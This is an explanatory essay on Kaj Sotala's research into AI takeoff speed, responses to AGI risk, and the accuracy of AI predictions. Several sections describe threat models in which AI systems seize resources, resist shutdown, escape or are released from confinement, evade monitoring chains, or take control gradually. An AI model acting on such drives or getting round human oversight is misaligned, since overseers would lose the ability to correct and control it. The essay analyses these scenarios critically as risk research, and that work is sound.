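# Kaj Sotala on AI takeoff: the early analyses and the revisions prompted by language models

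## Background: the takeoff question and the survey of responses to AGI risk

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI that far exceeds it. How people should prepare depends a good deal on whether it would take days or decades. A small group of researchers argued about this long before there were large language models, the neural networks that learn to predict text and then, with further training, answer questions and carry out tasks. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer and former AI safety researcher, was one of them.

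Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle new problems across many domains about as well as a person can. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking that matters. Writers usually call a takeoff hard, or fast, if it lasts days to months, and soft, or slow, if it lasts years to decades. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive.

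Three questions are easy to confuse: when AGI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, and how dangerous AI is at any given point. Someone might expect AGI only in 2080 and still think that takeoff would last a week, or expect it in five years with decades of gradual improvement to follow. AI could also be dangerous before AGI arrives. In *Kaj's shortform feed*, Sotala doubts that AGI is near, but thinks it would be a mistake to infer that the near-term risk of human extinction is insignificant, since a system could become very powerful in some domains while staying far below people in others.

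Sotala did most of his research for two organizations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk. His *Academic Papers* lists talks on AGI safety from 2009 onward and two studies of past AI predictions, the first with Stuart Armstrong in 2012 and the second in 2014. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, attributed Sotala's part in the 2014 study to his time as a researcher there. Sotala had left by 2013, when MIRI published his survey of responses to AGI risk as a technical report. The announcement of *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* on the discussion site LessWrong calls him a "past MIRI researcher", although the 2015 journal version still gives MIRI as his affiliation. By September 2016 he was at the Foundational Research Institute, according to *AI Researcher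 Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016), which lists a recommended grant of $20,000 for his work on teaching human values to AI. His 2017 paper on superintelligence and his 2018 chapter on routes to catastrophe both date from his time there. He now makes his living as an emotion coach and Substack writer.

### The case that AGI could be catastrophic

Sotala wrote *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Sotala (2013) said it was the paper he was proudest of. It starts from the fact that many researchers expected AGI within twenty to a hundred years, and draws on about three hundred works to survey what people had proposed to do about the risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more.

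Their case for taking the risk seriously has a slow form and a fast form. The slow form is about automation and doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. Firms replace workers with machines that are cheaper, faster or less prone to error, but narrow AI, which does one kind of task, needs extensive rework for each new job. As machines take over the easy tasks, work that calls for adaptability becomes a growing share of the economy, so the reward for building AGI rises. Once AGIs exist, people hand them more and more decisions, until replacing them would be very hard even if they stopped obeying.

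Sotala and Yampolskiy describe three ways a fast takeoff could happen. A hardware overhang arises if computing power is already cheap and plentiful when someone works out the software, so that AGI can run in thousands or millions of copies almost at once. They cite estimates of the brain's capacity ranging from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, compared with 10^16 floating-point operations per second for the fastest supercomputer of November 2012, but warn that the two units do not convert reliably. In a speed explosion, AGIs design faster hardware and run on it, which lets them design the next generation in less time. In an intelligence explosion, AGIs improve the quality of the software, with each AGI building a smarter successor.

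Such a takeoff might look soft until late, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that people do a share *h* of the work of improving AI, and that machines do the rest in negligible time. Development then runs at 1/*h* times its original pace. Cutting the human share from 100% to 50% only doubles the pace, but cutting it to 1% makes the pace a hundred times the original. (Sotala and Yampolskiy write that going from 50% to 1% could make development ninety-nine times faster; measured from the halfway stage, the formula gives fifty.) These gains depend heavily on machine time being negligible, and would level off much sooner if experiments or chip manufacture took a fixed amount of time.

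Sotala and Yampolskiy rely on two arguments from earlier writers to explain why powerful AGIs might do harm. The first is that extra resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so an AGI with ordinary aims might seize computers or resist shutdown without any hostility to people. The second is that human values are so complex that nobody knows how to write them down. A machine told to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible might alter their brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to supply. Leaving out a single value could spoil the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives the example of an AGI with no regard for novelty, which might fill a solar system with minds that repeat one optimal experience forever. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that because one unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe even if others were safe, a solution has to cover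 nearly all AGIs, which many proposals fail to do.

### Responses by society, from outside the system and from inside it

The societal proposals run from doing nothing to giving up the technology. Regulation is one of the more developed. In the most detailed version Sotala and Yampolskiy found, an international treaty would set up a body of experts, and states would have to regulate or temporarily ban a line of research once the experts agreed there was reasonable concern about it. The objections are serious. A single country that stayed out could make the scheme fail, and would have a military and economic motive to stay out. AGI research needs less visible infrastructure than nuclear weapons do, and there is no clear line between narrow AI and AGI for a law to refer to. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation anyway, mainly because they thought an arms race was among the worst possible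 outcomes, though they admitted they did not know what form of regulation would work.

Sotala and Yampolskiy are less favorable toward integration, the idea that AGIs could live under human law and trade with people. The economist Robin Hanson argues that humans need not care much what AGIs want, so long as the AGIs respect property rights. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that gains from trade do not guarantee a living. They cite Britain's horses, whose number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below two million by 1924, because the wage at which they could compete with engines no longer covered their feed. Someone would also have to enforce the law against AGIs, and ultimately only other AGIs could do that, so integration requires the safe AGI it was supposed to make unnecessary.

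External constraints restrict what an AGI can do but leave its goals unchanged. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered confinement, which cuts an AGI off from most of the outside world, a sensible first line of defense against weaker systems but no protection against a true superintelligence. AGIs could also monitor other AGIs. Armstrong proposed a chain in which people check a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system checks a somewhat more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that the chain needs a trustworthy system at the bottom, which may be no easier to build than a trustworthy superintelligence, and that any link may misjudge the smarter system above it. Mutual monitoring can catch a single AGI that goes wrong, but it doesn't help if most of them share the same flaw.

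Internal constraints are part of the AGI's own design. An Oracle AI, for example, would only answer questions, but its owners would have reasons to let it do more. Trading algorithms already acted within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each decision, and Sotala and Yampolskiy expected the same pressure in warfare and corporate management. Even an AI that only answered questions could end up making the decisions. They cite a concern about APACHE, an expert system that advises doctors: as trust in it grows, disagreeing with its recommendations becomes harder, until in effect it dictates treatment.

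With value learning, the AGI would infer from human behavior what people want, and then act on it. One difficulty is that human desires change, contradict each other and include desires about desires, such as an addict's wish not to want a drug. Yudkowsky's answer was to have the AGI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that this might mean modeling everyone on Earth and how their values would develop together. The AGI would also have to behave safely before it had the computing power to finish working this out. They still ranked value learning above the other ways of building ethics into an AGI, because it was the only one that seriously accounted for the complexity of human values.

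For what they call the medium term, they favored regulation, confinement, Oracle AI, motivational weaknesses (such as goals so easy to satisfy that the AGI gains little by rebelling), and enhancing human abilities, especially by running human minds on computers. They regarded these as ways to buy time. For the long term, they put value learning first. They considered human-like architectures a less reliable alternative that might be easier to build, and formal verification (mathematical proof that a change to the AGI preserves its goals) a tool for either approach.

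Laboratories have not followed this ranking closely. Sotala and Yampolskiy had judged reinforcement learning, in which a system earns reward for good behavior and works out the rules for itself, unworkable for AGI, but it is now a routine part of training language models. They worried that a system pursuing reward would stay safe only while people could stop it from getting the reward in other ways, and that good behavior in tests would not guarantee good behavior elsewhere. The first worry fits current models only loosely because, as Sotala pointed out in a 2025 comment, they receive reward during training but not in use. The second applies to them unchanged. Commercial products also use something close to an external constraint. In 2025 Anthropic's model Claude Opus broke off in mid-sentence and closed the chat after Sotala asked how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier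 planets. He guessed that the setting's genetically engineered characters had triggered a bioengineering filter. Such a filter guards mainly against misuse by people, whereas Sotala and Yampolskiy were thinking of AGIs with aims of their own.

### Takeoff speed and the choice of response

Several of these proposals work only if there is time. Integration needs a soft takeoff, because a small group of AGIs that gained power quickly could ignore any institution that people had prepared. Solving ethical problems one at a time as they come up also needs a soft takeoff. So do schemes in which AGIs learn human values gradually by working alongside people, because in a hard takeoff the AGI may be in control before it has learned those values.

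A soft takeoff has its own risks, however. It leaves time for many AGIs to spread through the economy, which makes a later takeoff harder to contain, and competition among them may favor the least scrupulous. A soft takeoff may also become a hard one, as in Sotala and Yampolskiy's scenario where a hardware breakthrough ends ten years of apparent calm.

Sotala and Yampolskiy gave priority to safe design. Integration schemes need safe AGIs, and the right design might turn out well even in a hard takeoff, so work on design is useful at either speed. This seems a good argument for assigning the next researcher to design. It is a weaker argument for expecting design to succeed, because a hard takeoff also leaves the least time to find and correct mistakes. Sotala and Yampolskiy call a takeoff hard if AGI takes control within "a few years or less", a broader definition than usual, because society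 might not manage to react even in a few years. Their doubts about integration therefore cover some scenarios that other writers would call slow.

A literature review can show which arguments and objections exist, which questions remain unanswered, and where experts disagree. Sotala and Yampolskiy make good use of that disagreement, arguing that when forecasts of AGI conflict this much, nobody should be confident that it is near or that it is far off. But a review cannot show which arguments are true. Most of the works they cover are arguments about systems that did not exist, so ten papers in agreement may amount to one line of reasoning that ten people found plausible. Sotala and Yampolskiy's own verdicts are informed judgments rather than findings. They keep these verdicts separate from the summaries, under headings marked "our view", and say that they "do not have final answers".

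### Several routes to catastrophe

Sotala's later work treats the slow and fast forms of the 2015 argument as separate routes to the same outcome. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala identified four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage over humans, one of them gradual, and noted that they could combine. Sotala's 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, extended the analysis to AI that falls well short of superintelligence.

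A risk is disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough for disaster, and conjunctive if all of them have to hold. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a disjunctive risk is at least as probable as its most likely condition, and a conjunctive risk is at most as probable as its least likely one. For example, if three independent conditions each have a 10% chance of holding, the chance of disaster is about 27% (1 − 0.9³) when any one is enough and 0.1% when all three are required. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) accepted the common criticism that the standard story (one AGI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world) has too many specific details to be likely, but replied that it is only one of many possible stories.

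He loosened it in several places. Bostrom had defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination. Sotala added the major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe on the scale of ten million deaths. An AI could reach that level with a few "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, and be unremarkable at everything else. How much capability would be dangerous depends on the defenses at the time. The AI also doesn't have to escape, since its owners might release it for profit, out of principle, or because they trust it. It might even stay formally confined and still run a company because nobody dares to ignore its advice, as in the APACHE problem but on a larger scale.

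Rivals also affect when an AGI would act. A lone AGI has good reason to wait until it is sure to win, but one with rivals may act despite poor odds because a rival could move first and it expects its odds to get worse. In the scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems of modest ability reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

In his "gradual takeover" scenario, which involves no fast takeoff, companies, governments and individuals hand functions over to narrow AI systems, and upgrades give some of these systems general intelligence. By the time the systems make all the decisions, people depend on them too much to take back control. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) also lists alternative routes to disaster, with separate entries for cyber and biological attacks, loss of control, concentration of power and a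 worldwide shift toward authoritarian rule.

Adding routes makes the overall case less dependent on any one story, but it does not establish how likely a catastrophe is. Each of Sotala's scenarios requires a particular combination of the size of the AI's advantage, when it turns against humans, the source of its capability, how it gains autonomy and the number of AIs. The routes also share assumptions, such as that people will fail to give AI the right values, and if a shared assumption is wrong, many of the routes fail together. In the chapter, a slow takeoff is no longer a reason to expect safety, though it still affects which responses might work. In the discussion of his post, Sotala suggested that regulation might help if many corporations came to run their daily business on early AGI systems, but he added that the rules would have to get a lot of nuances right and that he was no expert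 on regulation.

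## The record of past AI predictions: the studies with Stuart Armstrong

Sotala and Yampolskiy's case against confident AGI forecasts relied on how widely the forecasts disagree. Sotala and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already measured that disagreement. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), they examined six decades of predictions and concluded that experts had shown no special skill at predicting when AI would arrive. That conclusion rested partly on a misread spreadsheet.

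### The predictions and what they seemed to show

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected the predictions for the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. They found 257 from 1950 onward, and 95 of them gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. The rest included philosophical claims, such as that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Sotala sorted the predictions into categories, and Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year.

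Armstrong published the collection and his rules in *AI timeline prediction data*. He used the midpoint if a source gave a range, the year itself if it gave a year with a 50% chance, and the median expert's prediction if it reported a group's opinions. He didn't adjust dates for partial or superintelligent AI, because the two kinds of prediction were about equally common. He had to use judgment for phrases like "within thirty years", which might mean a range (with a midpoint of fifteen years) or a deadline. One of the 95 predictions was his own, made in 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207, but he no longer stood by it.

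The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. In a follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) put the standard deviation at 26 years, even excluding dates after 2100. With dates this spread out, most of the predictions must be well off, whatever the right date is, though the middle of the range could still be about right.

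Armstrong and Sotala then compared 62 predictions they judged to be by experts with 33 by non-experts, and saw almost no difference. Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed were distributed in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that expertise did not visibly improve predictions, and that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones.

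They also tested two popular theories about why people choose the dates they do. The first is that predictors put AI about twenty years away so that they can claim to be working on something important and retire before anyone can check. The cluster of predictions at 16 to 25 years fits this, though Armstrong and Sotala called it only weak evidence. The second, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Sotala estimated life expectancies for 55 of the predictors and found that only 12 of the predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012) had reported 6 out of 37 in an earlier version of the test.

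### The error, and what survives it

Katja Grace found the mistake while reusing the data for AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of AI. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) points out that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. Eight columns recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, and one of these, headed "expert authority", had exactly 62 entries. It seems to have covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. AI researchers who gave an argument, such as Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, were therefore counted as non-experts, while the journalist Brad Darrach was counted as an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their finding was an error.

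Armstrong then redid the comparison with four groups. The table below combines his percentages with median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. Each date is roughly the first year by which the predictor seemed to think AI was more likely than not to have arrived.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in over 75 years | Median date (predictions since 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
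| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

So the groups do differ, though the last two had only six recent predictions each. The differences don't tell us which group was right.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a separate problem with the comparison to failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, three of the ten-year predictions have failed, along with two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of the whole collection, even though people made the same mix of predictions each time. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines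 than the rest. Armstrong and Sotala found that the two groups looked the same, so the older and newer predictions probably came from different distributions, which is nearly the reverse of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

Comparing old and new predictions directly gives their view some support. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead. But most of these predictions were made within twenty years of one another, and the six from before 1980 were clearly more optimistic. A constant distance also doesn't by itself discredit the predictions, because some reasonable beliefs produce it. Someone who thinks that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already, will always see even odds of its arriving within about twenty years.

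The finding that people don't tend to predict AI just before their own deaths holds up well. If they did, the young would predict longer waits than the old, but AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation between age and predicted wait of only −0.017. That analysis used 65 predictions, excluding duplicates, survey results, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. The finding that predictions disagree widely also holds up. The evidence for a cluster around twenty years is weaker, because Armstrong's later figure of 36% covers a window of fifteen years instead of ten, and the share varies a lot between groups.

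### Whose predictions get published

The collection is not a fair sample of what researchers believed. Sotala made this point in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* (2013), which Armstrong posted for him. In 1973 Donald Michie polled 63 people working in or near AI about when machines would reach adult human level. Of these, 17 chose twenty years or less, 20 chose fifty years, and 26 chose more than fifty. The poll had no option between twenty and fifty years, so its median of fifty is rough, but it is still far longer than the timelines in the six published predictions from before 1980, which were all under thirty years.

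People who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it, and publishers have more reason to publish their work. The way researchers collect predictions can also favor early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* cites a bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original collection counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. Surveys should be less affected by these biases, so AI Impacts compared them with published statements and estimated the bias at under a decade.

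Optimists are also more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this could shift expert predictions by decades, based on the gaps between the predictions of AGI researchers, other AI researchers and everyone else. That seems to be an upper limit, since some of the gap may reflect what the researchers know.

### A scheme for judging predictions

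Both papers aim to help people judge new predictions as well as old ones. The first step is to identify the type of claim, which may be a date or outcome, a scenario (if this happens, that will follow), a plan (if someone does this, it will work), or a general statement about the field, such as that AI is impossible. The next is to ask what supports it. Armstrong and colleagues list causal models, extrapolated trends, the "outside view" (treating the case as one of a class of similar cases), philosophical argument, and the judgment of experts or non-experts.

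An assessor then restates the claim so that evidence could refute it, and looks for unstated assumptions. For models that only extend a pattern, Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether the pattern would still have held if history had gone a little differently. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does well on this test. Robin Hanson's model, which uses the timing of earlier economic revolutions to predict the date of the next, does badly because a change of climate or a lack of coal could have moved those earlier dates by centuries.

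The rest depends on someone's judgment. Drawing on the psychologist James Shanteau's research, Armstrong and colleagues hold that experts do well when a task repeats, splits into parts and gives quick feedback. Predicting the date of AGI has almost none of these features. The difficulty also depends on whether the remaining work is "grind", which can be done with enough effort and money, or "insight", which needs new ideas. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take. Both papers illustrate how hard insight is to date with the example of predicting when someone will solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

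### Dartmouth and four other cases

The 2014 paper applies the scheme to five famous predictions, beginning with the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The proposal was a plan for ten men to spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. The organizers expected a significant advance on at least one of these, which is specific enough to check.

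The prediction rested mainly on expert judgment, and the experts were about the best available. They included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed IBM's first mass-produced computer. Several had built working machines or programs, so they had direct feedback about what computers could do. They had also split the problem into parts and knew about difficulties such as the inefficiency of exhaustive search.

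Armstrong and colleagues then reconstruct what the organizers must have assumed. The organizers had often solved hard problems by starting with a simple model and improving it, and they thought intelligence would yield to the same method. They also judged how hard a task would be for a computer by how hard it is for people. Computers could already do arithmetic that takes people great skill, so the organizers had little reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence. These assumptions were not obviously wrong in 1955, although philosophers had long warned that the mind was complicated.

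Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal deserved more trust than almost any rival forecast of its time, but was badly wrong. They blame the error on everyday words such as "culture" and "informal", which hid how much there was to program. They would have preferred the same plan with more uncertainty expressed.

Hubert Dreyfus, by contrast, was a philosopher with no background in computing who compared AI research to alchemy in 1965. Readers had little reason to trust him over the experts, but he was right that the optimism would fade and that the programs of the day would fail to handle ambiguity and context. He went too far in suggesting that digital computers were close to their limits.

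The other three verdicts are more mixed:

- **John Searle's Chinese room** (1980) is a thought experiment meant to show that a program could behave as if it understood Chinese without understanding anything. Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from the intuitions behind it. They judged two correct, including that AI built from hand-written symbols would fail. They thought it too early to judge the third, that a project using brain-like components would beat one using ordinary computers. The success of language models, which run on ordinary digital chips, seems to count against it.
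- **Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009**, published in 1999, came out fairly well. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of 172 statements and rated 42% true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues found impressive for claims that specific. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147, so they advise trusting his trend lines more than his judgment.
- **Steve Omohundro's "AI drives"** (2008) is an early form of the argument about resources and self-preservation that Sotala and Yampolskiy later used. Armstrong and colleagues accept that such drives could emerge, but say that the claim that they very probably would needs further assumptions.

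They conclude from the five cases that every predictor was overconfident and that explicit models did better than intuition. A reader objected, in *Isn’t this article highly susceptible to hindsight bias?*, that bold failures become famous while cautious forecasts are forgotten. Someone conceded the point in a reply but argued that polls, which don't have this problem, also show overconfidence. The objection seems strong against claims about how often experts fail, but weaker against the scheme itself, which needs only instructive examples.

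### How accurate recent forecasts have been

Early published predictions about AI mostly expected progress too soon, but recent forecasts of what AI can do have more often underestimated it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters", who have strong records at forecasting in general. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Averaged over this question and three benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%. Four questions is a small sample, but the same people were too optimistic about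 green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology.

Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. This fits the 2014 advice to prefer models, though the rule had an advantage because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, which is a reason not to dismiss a set of predictions just because they differ.

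A survey of forecasts for 2025 had a very different sample, in which half of the 421 respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecasts were almost exactly right for a set of difficult mathematics problems (40%, against an actual 40.7%), somewhat high for a test of fixing software (88% against 80.9%), and too low for cybersecurity exercises (62% against 82%). Respondents also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the three companies reached $30.4 billion. Many had extended a trend of doubling or tripling each year, but revenue grew nearly fivefold, so extrapolation can also produce forecasts that are too low. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's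 most important problem when about 0.6% did.

Experts have sometimes done better over longer periods. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a 2016 survey of 352 experts, who correctly expected AI to be writing high school history essays by 2023. One of their mistakes was being 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by 2023.

A good short-term record doesn't settle whom to believe about the longer term. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions with known answers was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk by 2100. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to overtake human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

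## The 2017 argument from human expertise

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala asks how much more capable than people AI could become, and how much time and how many resources that would take. Past predictions showed how unreliable dates for AGI were, but not how fast AI would improve after reaching human level, and AI research had no theory that could answer his questions. He therefore reviewed what psychologists knew about human experts and considered what a machine with fewer limitations might do by similar means.

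### The objection from unpredictability

Some critics thought extra intelligence would soon stop being useful. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, argued that uncertainty grows the further ahead anyone predicts, and that reducing it takes exponentially more computation. Weather is the standard example. Forecasters have few measurements compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and small initial errors grow until the forecast is useless. If human societies behave similarly, a superintelligence might be able to predict only a little further ahead than people can.

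Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but argues that people may be nowhere near them. He adds that the existence of limits is not evidence about how long AI would take to go from below human level to above it.

The objection is about prediction, so Sotala needed a definition of intelligence that also involves prediction. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected seventy definitions and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its intelligence is the reward it can collect across all possible environments, with simpler ones counting for more. To score well, it has to learn from few observations which actions bring reward. Sotala's first question then becomes how much better than people AI could get at using small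 amounts of data to learn which actions best further its goals. He assumes that human expertise is the same ability within one domain, which makes firefighters and chess players relevant to superintelligence.

The definition leaves out the means to act. A system might know exactly which chip to build next and still have to wait for a factory to make it.

### How people become experts

The psychologist Gary Klein found that weighing up all the options is typical of novices. Experts mostly recognize a situation as a familiar type, so they know which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what should happen next and how people usually respond. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making. If the situation is unfamiliar, the expert runs a mental simulation. A firefighter planning a rescue, for example, might imagine attaching a harness in different places and work out whether each would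 injure the person.

In one of Klein's cases, a fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire in a one-story house, with little effect. The room was hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, and strangely quiet for that much heat. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. According to Klein, he had automatically compared the scene with a learned pattern, or mental representation, of kitchen fires, and the scene didn't match.

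People build up such patterns through practice with feedback. This fits Shanteau's conditions for good expert judgment, which the 2014 paper on famous predictions also used. Shanteau lists weather forecasters, test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters among the professions that perform well, and clinical psychologists, court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those that perform badly. People in the second group may never find out whether they were right.

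Feedback helps only when there is something to learn from it. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, agreed that experts' intuition deserves trust only in domains of "high validity", where identifiable cues have a stable relationship to what happens next. They rated the validity of medicine and firefighting as fairly high, and that of predicting individual stock prices and long-term political events as near zero. In poker and warfare, skill reliably improves the odds but does not guarantee success. Sotala adds that people can predict geopolitical events up to about a year ahead with reasonable accuracy, but do little better than chance at three to five years.

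### Larger simulations

Sotala argues that machines need something like these patterns because they can't calculate every possibility either. Deep learning systems already learn for themselves which features of their data matter. In his early draft, Sotala expected AI to develop "roughly human-like mental representations". He was more careful in the revised version, writing that only some of an AI's models need to resemble human ones and that existing systems' models were much more limited.

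He then divides expertise into a stock of accurate patterns and the ability to combine them in simulations, and asks how far AI could improve on each. According to Klein, people's simulations usually involve about three causal factors and six steps, probably because working memory is small. Computer models can already handle tens of thousands of variables, although combining very different kinds of knowledge in one simulation would take far more computing power.

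Sotala illustrates the possible value of better simulation with Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest whose best participants became known as superforecasters. They answered questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a given date, mostly without special knowledge of the subject. Tetlock measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for yes-or-no questions adds the squared errors of the probabilities given to "yes" and "no", then averages the sums over all forecasts. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if it happens. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.5, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 2.

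Superforecasters scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other participants, and reached 0.07 by the end of the second. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. A better-known claim that they beat intelligence analysts with access to secret data by about 30% has weaker support. It comes from a newspaper column citing an unnamed participant, and Sotala warns that nobody has published the analysts' results.

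Much of their success came from breaking questions down. When Bill Flack had to estimate whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium, he first checked whether it would still be detectable after several years. He then listed how it could have got there: Israel might have poisoned Arafat, Palestinian enemies might have done so, or someone might have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. For each possibility, he asked what else would have to be true.

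An AI could investigate each possibility separately and have a main process combine the results. Sotala illustrates this with LIDA, a computer model of the mind in which pieces of information compete for attention and one wins at a time. His hypothetical AI would let several winners proceed at once and share what they learned. Human teams give a rough idea of the benefit. They beat similarly trained individuals by 0.05 to 0.10 Brier points in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second, even though each member had to read much of the same material and could share it only in writing.

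Sotala also uses the superforecasters against Lawrence's objection. They worked a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than other participants, yet they could predict about three times as far ahead. Better foresight therefore doesn't always take exponentially more effort. This is a good reply for periods of up to a year, the longest the contest covered, but it is in tension with his case for larger simulations. If superforecasters did better without considering many more factors, their advantage probably lay in choosing the right ones. Klein's example of a professor who predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to market reform also supports this explanation. The professor used only three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange), while less skilled experts could name two and ran no simulation.

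### Patterns that people miss

Choosing the right factors is a matter of pattern recognition, for which Sotala cited working systems. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, made moves that watching professionals considered creative. Other software could use people's Facebook "likes" to build personality profiles slightly more accurate than those made by their friends.

More ambitiously, Sotala argues that how predictable a domain is depends partly on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory they could use to decide what to measure. Individual human behavior, which people predict poorly, might become similarly predictable to an AI. An AI probably still couldn't predict rare shocks. Tetlock found no sign that superforecasters could foresee an event like the attacks of September 11, 2001, but thought they could forecast what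 followed, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. An AI could likewise do without a master plan and react to events faster and better than its opponents.

Meteorology is one example of success, but nobody knows how many other domains are like it. None of this shows that any particular domain would see similar success.

### How quickly AI could get there

Larger simulations need better hardware or better algorithms. Sotala regards hardware progress as hard to predict, and notes that an AI couldn't enlarge its working memory just by adding memory chips, because working memory in people seems to depend partly on telling relevant information from irrelevant, which is closer to a software problem. Better algorithms depend largely on mathematics and computer science, which an AI could study without waiting for the outside world. He suggests combining theorem provers, which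 can identify valid steps, with a learned sense of which steps are worth taking. A system that became a superhuman mathematician this way could then design better software.

The AI would also have to learn quickly. Some people learn much faster than others from the same experience, and they tend to have better working memory and attention. Sotala asks whether the benefits of intelligence run out near the top of the human range, and cites a fifty-year study of exceptionally able people. Even within the top 1% of ability, 32% of the highest quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20% of the lowest quarter, and 7.5% earned patents, compared with 3.8%. Among people in the top one in 10,000, 19% earned patents. He adds that human intelligence is limited by factors unrelated to its usefulness, such as the size of the birth canal and the energy a brain consumes, so it would be a coincidence if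 more intelligence stopped being useful exactly where those limits fall.

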